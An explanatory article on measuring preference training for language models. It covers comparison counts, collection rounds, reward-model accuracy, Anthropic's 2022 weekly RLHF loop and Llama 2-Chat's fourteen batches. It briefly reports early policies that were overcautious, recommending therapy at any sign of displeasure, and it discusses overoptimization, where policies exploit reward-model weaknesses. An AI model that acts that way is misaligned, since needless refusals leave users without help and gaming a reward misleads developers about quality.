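# Preference dataset size and rounds of collection as measures of alignment training

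## What a comparison, a reward model and a collection round are

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives them knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add those tendencies afterwards, and one of the main methods is preference training, in which people look at two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Each judgment is a comparison, and a set of comparisons is a preference dataset. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well.

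A model's behavior after this training depends on both the amount of training and the model's size, usually counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the two interact. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes at the AI company Anthropic. On standard language tests given without worked examples, the small models got worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better. They warned that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for large ones. So comparing a small model that had little preference training with a large one that had a lot does not show which difference changed the behavior.

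Separating model size from preference training requires a number for each. Model size has an obvious one, and the usual candidates for preference training are the number of comparisons and the number of rounds in which developers collected them. There is little public evidence on either candidate. Lambert notes in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

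### From one judgment to a trained policy

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes several comparisons from the "helpful and harmless" dataset that Anthropic released. In one, a person asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. In the first response, the assistant asks what kind of running the person is interested in. In the second, it says sure and asks what kind of program the person is looking for. The annotator chose the first. For each comparison, the dataset contains the prompt (with any earlier turns of the conversation), the chosen response and the rejected response.

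That record shows only which response was better, so both could still be bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part of the same dataset. They judged 43.7% of them harmful; the annotators had picked these because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a sensible answer.

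The comparison first goes to the reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

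The probability depends only on the gap Δ, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of −5 and −6. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against human choices kept out of training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very well, and models trained on the helpful and harmless mixture were slightly under-confident.

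Training uses the pairwise loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))], where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the other, which means it gives that choice a probability of 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would be −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. The strength of one comparison's push on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A comparison that the reward model already gets right by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect on the parameters.

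Gaps vary widely in real data, though every comparison adds one to the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and averaged the models' gaps for each comparison. The average for the running routine was 0.0027, which means a probability of about 50% that the chosen response is preferred. The average was 9.16, a probability above 99.9%, for a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

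Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model that is learning to respond. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This stage uses no new human judgments. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 33,207 training prompts with human rankings for the reward model, and a separate 31,144 prompts without human labels for the policy. Developers can run this stage for longer or shorter on the same comparisons, so the size of the preference dataset does not determine how much they trained the policy.

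A different quantity tracks that. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the policy it started as. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting one, and averages. Identical policies give 0. If the sampled responses are typically 20 times as probable as they used to be, the KL divergence is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. Developers usually subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

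objective = average score − β × KL divergence.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to Wang and colleagues, this penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. When the policy moves farther from that text, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

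Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that, up to a constant for each prompt, the score equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under the policy that best satisfies the objective above divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression in place of r in the pairwise loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. With β at 0.1, reaching a score gap of 1 means raising the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one about 22,000-fold (e to the power 10) relative to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model also restrains the policy, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The policy's preference training under DPO therefore consists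 entirely of some number of passes over the comparisons.

### Batches, rounds and versions

Developers rarely collect all their comparisons at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT team described the last two steps of its training as a loop in which it collects more comparisons on the current best policy, then trains a new reward model, then a new policy. Each pass through the loop is a round. In practice, most of the team's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT's data collection was close to a single round.

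A batch is smaller than a round and consists of the comparisons gathered in one collection period. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the early weeks go largely to calibration and a larger share of the early data is likely to be discarded. A version is a named policy that comes out of a round. Batches and versions need not match one to one. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons for Meta's chat model in weekly batches over several months but named only five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

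Developers collect new rounds of comparisons because the policy changes. A reward model trained on an earlier policy's responses may score a newer policy's responses inaccurately, and Touvron and colleagues considered it important to gather comparisons on the latest policy before each new tuning run. On-policy data are comparisons between responses from the current policy or a very recent one. Distribution shift is the change in prompts, responses or judgments from one round to the next. A new round usually brings more comparisons, newer comparisons and a new reward model, so a count of rounds combines all three changes in one number.

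The word "round" is also used more loosely. Wang and colleagues report results for up to five "rounds" without any new human comparisons. In each round they refitted the reward model to the original data, adjusting it so that it would still distinguish between the latest policy's responses, and then trained the policy again. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, the policy's responses on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts beat the starting model's 39% of the time after the first round, 62% after the second, 73% after the third and 67% after the fourth. This report counts a round only if it includes new comparisons, but a reader who saw only "round 3" in a table couldn't tell which sense was meant.

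### What counts as one comparison

Papers count different things when they report the number of comparisons, though it looks like the firmer measure because it is a plain count. An early study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used comparisons among four responses, so a single judgment covered more than a pair.

When annotators rank responses, the number of prompts does not determine the number of comparisons. To save time, the InstructGPT team asked each annotator to rank between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The 33,207 ranked prompts could therefore yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, including ties. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the number of pairs only as "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of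 prompts.

Those pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows and adds no information. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of the 362,880 possible orders. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit (it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones) within a single pass, because each of a prompt's K responses appeared in as many as K−1 separate updates. The team then processed all the pairs from one prompt together and divided their loss by the number of pairs. This gave every prompt the same weight regardless of how many responses the annotator ranked, so the prompt in effect became the unit of data.

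Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses at every turn of a conversation, and according to Bai and colleagues, a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Comparisons from the same conversation share a topic, an annotator and much of their text. Four comparisons from four different conversations would probably teach a reward model more, though the count is the same.

The number of comparisons in a dataset also depends on how a team treats ties and near-ties. The InstructGPT team dropped ties. Anthropic dropped ties and also left out comparisons marked with the weakest available preference. Meta required annotators to choose and kept every strength of preference, including pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", so Anthropic's rule would have given Meta a smaller count. Meta did leave out safety comparisons in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over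 a safe one. Its two final reward models, each tested on its own type of data, agreed with annotators on only about 55% of the "negligibly better" or "unsure" pairs, compared with 81% and 94% of pairs marked "significantly better".

Many of the comparisons that survive such rules may still be of little use. Wang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's training data by the average score gap from their ten reward models, cut it into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out data, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The sorting is a little circular, because it relied on reward models trained on the same labels. Still, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 lowest-ranked validation pairs, compared with 96% of the 500 highest, so the low groups do seem to contain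 many wrong labels.

Repeated passes over the data add training without adding comparisons. Extra passes seem to do reward models little good. The InstructGPT team found that reward models quickly overfit when trained for several passes, and Meta's team settled on one pass for the same reason. Wang's group saw accuracy on the training data keep climbing after the first pass while accuracy on test data did not. DPO users often make more than one pass. Chehbouni and colleagues, for example, made two, after an initial pass that trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. A policy trained that way and a reward model trained for one pass can therefore have the same dataset size but quite different amounts of training.

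Papers report different sizes for even a single public dataset. Bai and colleagues list 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, or 162,000 in all. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues list 122,387 and 43,966, or 166,353 in all. Wang and colleagues give 170,000, probably because they added the test data to the training data. Chehbouni and colleagues counted 160,800 training comparisons and 8,552 test comparisons, or 169,352 in all. The Llama 2 total is 2,999 less than that, and the cause is unclear.

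Papers also describe the data in different units. *UC-MOA* (2025) describes about 160,000 prompts with two responses each, and Rafailov and colleagues describe 170,000 dialogues. At about four comparisons per conversation, the number of separate dialogues would be closer to 40,000. Preprocessing can change the reported figure much more than these differences do. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removes samples longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and reports 70,781 training comparisons, less than half the usual number. These divide almost evenly between helpful and harmless, whereas the full dataset is about 73% helpful.

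## Anthropic's weekly online training in 2022

Anthropic was the first, at least in published work, to train a general chat assistant in regular rounds of preference training. For about five weeks of the project that Bai and colleagues describe, the company retrained its reward models and policies roughly once a week, and crowdworkers then compared responses from the new policies.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on narrower tasks. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, its researchers gathered labels continuously and retrained the reward model 19 times during a single policy run. They found the system hard to debug and often caught poor labels too late, so they recommended collecting in batches. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far.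 The label counts for its four successive reward models total about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes many iterations of the same process. Anthropic applied the process to open-ended conversation, ran it on a weekly schedule and tested whether newer comparisons were more useful than old ones.

Other researchers have used both the method and the data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for open-source developers, cites Anthropic's project and Meta's Llama 2 as demonstrations that this kind of training works. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains 54 reward models on Anthropic's released comparisons, partly because so many other researchers use them. Anthropic still pays people to compare responses. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lists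 "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks.

### Three tranches of comparisons

Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models in one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the other one counted as better. Bai and colleagues divide the results into three tranches by the kind of model that generated the responses.

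| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Starting model, with a reward model choosing among its responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The starting model had 52 billion parameters and had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic had trained it to respond as if a set of exemplary conversations came before every prompt, a technique called context distillation. For the rejection-sampling tranche, the same model generated several responses, usually 16, and the crowdworker was shown the one scored highest by a reward model trained on the base comparisons. The online tranche came from a succession of policies trained with reinforcement learning. Very roughly, these performed at least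 as well as the starting model did with the best of 64 responses chosen by a reward model.

The online data averages about 4,400 comparisons a week and makes up only 14% of the total. It contains no harmlessness comparisons, so "five weeks of online training" describes only the helpfulness data. Of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 involve only the starting model.

In one experiment, Bai and colleagues held the dataset at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share that concerned helpfulness rather than harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often the better response in one task and the worse response in the other. Uneven mixtures affected larger reward models less. Reward models trained on two datasets of the same size could therefore learn nearly opposite preferences.

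Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized these policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well as a response to a harmful request. The crowdworkers had also been picking the worse response at each turn, so the data contained few examples of sophisticated responses to such requests. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which required no new comparisons.

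### The weekly loop

Anthropic wanted newer comparisons because its reward models became less reliable at high scores. Bai and colleagues split the base and rejection-sampling data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave the policy higher scores than the second did, a sign of overoptimization. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

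The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. Their remedy was a loop:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current data, and let crowdworkers talk to it.
2. Collect comparisons between its responses. The policy has trained to score well, so these should fall in the high range where the reward model has seen little.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the earlier ones, and train new reward models on the combined data.
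4. Train new policies against the new reward models, and repeat.

Anthropic trained a new policy in each round, starting again from the context-distilled model, whereas "online" training normally means that one model keeps learning as data arrive. A policy from the fifth week had therefore gone through reinforcement learning once, just like a policy from the first week, but its reward model was trained on more and newer comparisons. This procedure doesn't make the KL divergence from the starting model add up over the rounds, so the number of rounds doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

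The rounds also overlapped because Anthropic deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in a training run. Some had also trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Anthropic used several policies to keep the comparisons varied, since reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would make the next batch of comparisons less varied too. It also let the researchers compare the policies directly and monitor progress. With this overlap, a comparison collected in the fourth week could involve a policy from the second, and only part of each week's data was on-policy for the newest model.

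### How accuracy rose with the number of comparisons

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the crowdworker preferred. Anthropic trained its reward models for one pass over the data, so a single training run gives a rough picture of accuracy at every dataset size up to the full one. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about the same amount, which makes each extra comparison worth less than the one before. For helpfulness data, they fitted

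accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but they use natural logarithms elsewhere. If they did so here, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

The online data increased the number of helpfulness comparisons from 96,000 to 118,000. By this formula, that increase should have raised accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the online data made a noticeable difference to the policies, the cause was probably the content of the new comparisons rather than their number.

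The trend was somewhat less consistent when the reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, probably because the two kinds of data are so different. When Anthropic trained reward models on the comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, the learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. The researchers could not find a simple rule for these curves. They suggested that the change might be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters.

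*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that on OpenAI's summarization data, doubling the number of comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1%, close to Anthropic's figure for dialogue. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. In Anthropic's formula, by contrast, doubling the model size raises accuracy less than half as much as doubling the data, whatever the base of the logarithm. Even for reward models, there seems to be no general rule for how many more comparisons would match the effect of a larger model.

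The labels also differed in quality. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of comparisons, while OpenAI's researchers agreed with their summarization labelers 77% of the time. The tasks likely explain part of this difference, since two replies in an open-ended conversation are harder to rank than two short summaries of one post.

### Why the reward model did worse on newer data

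Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three tranches, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70% from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% from the online tranche. Bai and colleagues saw the decline as a sign that the responses had improved, although someone who tracked only these numbers might conclude that the data or the training had deteriorated. The model's scores for the responses rose from each tranche to the next.

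They had seen the same pattern within the data. When they looked only at comparisons in which both responses scored above some threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons. Telling apart two sophisticated responses may take more ability than telling apart two crude ones. The reward model had also seen fewer examples of very good responses. And two responses that both score highly have similar scores, so the choice between them is closer to random.

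That last reason would hold even for a perfect reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the better response 74% of the time when the true score gap is 1.05 and 67% of the time when it is 0.71, and no reward model could predict their choices more accurately than that. Real gaps vary between comparisons, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that accuracy could fall by 7 percentage points without the reward model getting any worse.

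This makes accuracy a poor way to compare rounds unless the test set stays the same. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of helpfulness comparisons in each tranche, is about 71.8% without the online tranche and 70.9% across all three. Adding the online comparisons to the test set would lower measured accuracy by 0.9 points, about three times the gain that the formula predicts from adding them to the training set.

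### The equal-size experiment

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the online phase to those trained on only the base and rejection-sampling data. The comparison used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts win rates into points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a gap of 1 in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 points. But the comparison unfairly favored the online policies, which had about 20% more data and better training settings. Their reward model could process conversations twice as long, and the reinforcement learning algorithm reused each sample more times, which tends to make training more stable.

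Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. They trained one reward model on the roughly 44,000 base comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches, a nearly equal total. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies from various points in training and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

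So a larger dataset or better settings can't explain the whole advantage of the newer data. Dataset size is an incomplete measure of preference training, because people noticed a difference between two policies produced using the same number of comparisons.

It is less clear which feature of the mixture produced the gain. The mixture was about one third base data, one third rejection-sampling data and one third online data. The rejection-sampling comparisons, like the online ones, contained better responses than the base comparisons, and collecting them had required one reward model and no trained policy. A third run on an equal-sized mixture of only base and rejection-sampling data would have shown what the online comparisons added. Without that run, the gain could have come from either source, or from the wider range of quality in the mixture rather than how recent the data were.

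The prompts changed along with the responses. Each run drew some of its reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons, so the two policies were trained on different conversations. Midway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular workers a list of more advanced tasks to try, such as giving the model a long document and asking questions about it, so the later comparisons may have covered harder or more varied requests.

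Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers also changed and that its quality probably improved, which could account for some of the apparent success of online training. They add that experienced workers may have moved toward more esoteric conversations, which could have had the opposite effect. During the online phase, some workers could also edit a response, and the dataset then recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. Less than 10% of the online comparisons are of this kind, but they contain text that a person had improved, which no base comparison does. It would have helped to check for drifting standards, as OpenAI's summarization team had done. That team included the same kind of comparison in most batches and found that its labelers' preferences mostly stayed the same.

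*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI paper, came closer to isolating the effect of the data's age. It compared two summarization policies trained with 60,000 labels each. One set of labels covered only the original model's summaries, while the other was updated with the policy's own summaries as it trained. Judges preferred the second policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, updating the labels made no difference. The summarization results were noisy. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the paper attributes largely to variation between training runs. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments make it likely that newer comparisons are worth more on difficult tasks, but they don't reliably show how much more.

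Neither experiment shows how the benefit depends on the number of rounds. Anthropic's mixture pooled about five weeks of online data, and its researchers did not compare, for instance, two weeks with five. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later varied the number of rounds directly, using a simulated annotator.

### Predicted and actual ratings

Because reward-model scores convert to Elo points, Anthropic could predict how much crowdworkers would prefer each snapshot of a policy as it trained. For the final online policies, the predictions were much too high. To find out why, Bai and colleagues calculated the ratings in four ways:

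- from the reward model's scores on held-out prompts during training
- from its average scores on the conversations that crowdworkers actually had with the policies
- from the choices it would have made between responses in those conversations
- from the choices that the crowdworkers made

The same reward model produced both of the score-based ratings, so the large difference between them has to come from the conversations. On the held-out prompts, other models had written the earlier turns and the policy added only the final response. When crowdworkers tested the policies, the policies being compared wrote every assistant turn. Bai and colleagues attribute "a significant proportion" of the overestimate to this distribution shift, but don't give a percentage.

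Anthropic's researchers also suspected that score gaps might not be additive. Suppose the reward model scores response A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, which implies an 88% preference in each case. Adding the gaps puts A 4 points above C, which implies a 98% preference, but people may be far less unanimous. Replacing the scores with the reward model's choices made little difference to the ratings, however. The remaining discrepancy was between the reward model's choices and crowdworkers' choices in the same conversations, and it reflects real errors by the reward model. Weeks of comparisons on newer policies had not eliminated these errors. A rise in reward-model score from one round to the next is therefore weak evidence of how much a policy has improved, and direct comparisons by people are much better evidence.

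### What the data meant for smaller models

Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, but nearly all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models. The base comparisons were close to on-policy for the largest policy at the start of training, because it started from the same model that wrote the responses. The smallest policy wrote very different text, and its reward model had been trained on almost no text like it.

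The smaller policies were generally harder to train, and some runs became unstable. Bai and colleagues think this is likely because the reward models were scoring unfamiliar text. They were surprised that policies less than a fiftieth the size of the models that supplied the data improved at all, but crowdworkers preferred them to their starting versions. The researchers also tried matching each policy with a reward model of its own size, but small policies trained this way eventually got poor scores from a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

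The same comparisons were therefore not equally useful for training every policy. This complicates the finding that RLHF made small models worse on standard language tests and large ones better. Larger models may be better at learning from preferences without losing other abilities, but the comparisons also suited them better, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. Separating the two explanations would require collecting comparisons of each model's own responses.

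## Llama 2-Chat's fourteen data batches and five RLHF versions

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. It trained the model with the same kind of loop as Anthropic's but collected about 1.4 million comparisons, nearly nine times as many as in Anthropic's whole dataset. Touvron and colleagues list the number of comparisons in each weekly batch and follow the model through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Llama 2-Chat is therefore one of the few models for which both measures of preference training are public, and the two give quite different estimates of how far the training had progressed at a given time.

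### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta counts each response, together with its prompt and any earlier turns, as one "example", so every comparison contains two examples. The last two columns below are derived from Meta's figures.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example | Share of all comparisons so far | Share of all tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | under 1% | under 1% |
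| 2 | 17,072 | 555 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 30,146 | 603 | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 | 10% | 7% |
| 6 | 57,746 | 655 | 14% | 11% |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 | 20% | 16% |
| 8 | 95,235 | 670 | 26% | 21% |
| 9 | 127,235 | 675 | 35% | 29% |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 45% | 38% |
| 11 | 136,868 | 812 | 55% | 48% |
| 12 | 181,293 | 817 | 68% | 61% |
| 13 | 210,881 | 906 | 82% | 78% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 100% | 100% |
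| Total | 1,418,091 | 799 | | |

Halfway through the 14 weeks, Meta had collected only 20% of its comparisons, and it did not reach half until week 11. The last three batches contain 45% of the comparisons, and the last batch contains 18% of the comparisons but about 22% of the tokens, because the examples had become longer.

A hypothetical policy trained on the data available after week 7 would be 50% of the way along a scale of weeks, 20% of the way along a scale of comparisons and 16% of the way along a scale of tokens. The scale also changes the shape of any trend. A behavior that changed by the same amount every week would seem to change quickly at first and then level off if plotted against the number of comparisons.

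Anthropic found that reward-model accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the growth of a dataset can also be measured in doublings. Meta's running total grew 255-fold between the first batch and the last, or about eight doublings, and about 70% of those had occurred by week 7. The second batch quadrupled the total, while the last batch, though nearly 15 times as large as the second, raised it by only 21%. If every doubling improved accuracy equally, the second batch would have improved it about seven times as much as the last. However, this calculation treats all comparisons as alike, and Meta's changed considerably over the 14 weeks.

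It is also unclear whether to count the public data Meta started with. Meta needed reward models before it had comparisons of its own, so it began with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, more than two thirds of them from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses Llama 2 as an example of "hybrid" learning, in which an existing dataset stays in the training data as new batches are added. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all its own helpfulness comparisons, plus samples of its safety comparisons and of the public data. If all the public comparisons count, Meta's 14 batches did not quite double the total.

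Touvron and colleagues kept the public comparisons because they saw no harm from them and thought they might make it harder for the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But comparisons of other models' responses may be less useful than comparisons of responses from the model being trained. *frontier model post training*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions a failed attempt at the AI company Hugging Face to use one model's preference data for another. The attempt involved only a small data contract, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to count a public comparison as equal to a new one.

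### Which batches went into which version

Meta trained new versions of Llama 2-Chat as its reward models improved and it gathered more prompts. Touvron and colleagues do not say which batches went into which version.

If V5 used all 14 batches and the versions came out at roughly even intervals, V1 would have followed week 3, when Meta had about 53,000 comparisons, and V3 would have followed week 8, when it had about 376,000. If Meta instead trained a new version each time it had collected about another fifth of the comparisons, V1 would have followed week 7, with about 280,000 comparisons, and V3 would have followed week 11, with about 777,000. The second schedule gives V1 about five times as much data as the first, and V3 about twice as much. The assumption about V5 may also be wrong, since Meta could have collected the last batch using responses from V5 itself.

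So a researcher who measured a behavior in all five versions could plot it against the version number, but not against the number of comparisons. Lambert's *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023) praised Meta for showing how the versions progressed and asked for someone to share what was happening with the data and training at each step. A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), did this for its reward models by naming each one after the date of the latest batch in its training data.

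### More data and more accurate reward models

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the weekly data. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy generally improved as batches accumulated. Accuracy had not plateaued with all the existing data, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more annotation would improve it further.

This is compatible with steeply falling returns per comparison. Each of the last four batches raised Meta's running total by between 21% and 23%. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the total, it would have climbed by roughly the same amount in each of those four weeks, even though the batches grew from about 137,000 comparisons in week 11 to about 249,000 in week 14.

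The test data complicate the result further. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from every batch, so half of the test examples come from the first seven weeks, which supplied only 20% of the comparisons. Meta probably used these test sets to measure the effect of adding batches, although Touvron and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If it did, a reward model trained only on early batches was tested on many responses from later policies that were absent from its training data. Each added batch then made the training data both larger and more like the test data, and accuracy could have risen for either reason.

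The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test comparisons, and the final safety reward model agreed with them on 64.5% of the safety comparisons. GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the better answer, scored 58.6% and 58.1%. Meta's figures are lower than Anthropic's, which ranged from 67% to 74%, but much of the difference seems to come from Meta's comparisons being harder to predict, partly because Meta kept near-ties that Anthropic left out. The same helpfulness reward model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, even though Meta had built it mainly for its own. The public data in its training mixture probably helped there.

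Touvron and colleagues call reward-model accuracy one of the most important proxies for Llama 2-Chat's final performance. They argue that, everything else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the policy. Comparing the five versions can't test that claim because too much else changed between them.

### Progress against ChatGPT

Meta tracked the versions by how often their responses beat those of OpenAI's ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat's win rate passed 50% on both safety and helpfulness after V3. GPT-4 also judged the final results and favored Llama 2-Chat less strongly, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

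Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's reward models were not a neutral measure of Llama 2-Chat's progress. Each version had been trained to score well with a reward model built from much the same data. Meta also trained several candidates at each iteration and at first chose among them by their scores from the latest reward model. Picking the highest scorer tends to raise the score even when the candidates are equally good, so some of the rise from V1 to V5 would have appeared without any real improvement.

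Meta checked whether the reward models' scores still tracked response quality. Three annotators rated each response in a set on a seven-point scale, and the scores rose with the ratings. Meta also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets, and those scores did not diverge from the scores of its own reward models. Touvron and colleagues suggest that frequent reward model updates may have helped prevent overoptimization. That is plausible, but they had no comparison run with a fixed reward model.

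Human judges rated Llama 2-Chat less favorably than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. The prompts differed from those that GPT-4 judged, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The human result also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as its own model, and removing it from ChatGPT raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate from 36% to 44% with no further preference training.

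### What changed from batch to batch

The batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the annotators worked faster as they became familiar with the task. The larger batches therefore came from a different and more practiced group. Practice may have made their judgments more consistent, and so improved the quality of later comparisons.

Meta also asked annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and gradually move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. When Meta scored sampled responses to the prompts from each batch, both the median and the best scores fell over time, which Touvron and colleagues took as evidence that the prompts had become harder. In Anthropic's project, by contrast, the scores of the collected responses rose from each tranche to the next. A batch's average score depends on both the difficulty of its prompts and the quality of the policy,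 so it can rise or fall while the policy improves.

The conversations also became longer over the 14 weeks, and longer responses seem to account for most of the growth. The average response grew from 159 tokens to 259. Touvron and colleagues attribute the increase in tokens to deliberately collecting more samples with several turns. More turns explain some of the growth after week 9, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch, 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, and 4.3 in the last. This matters for anyone who studies how preference training affects the length of a model's answers, because response length changed along with everything else in the data.

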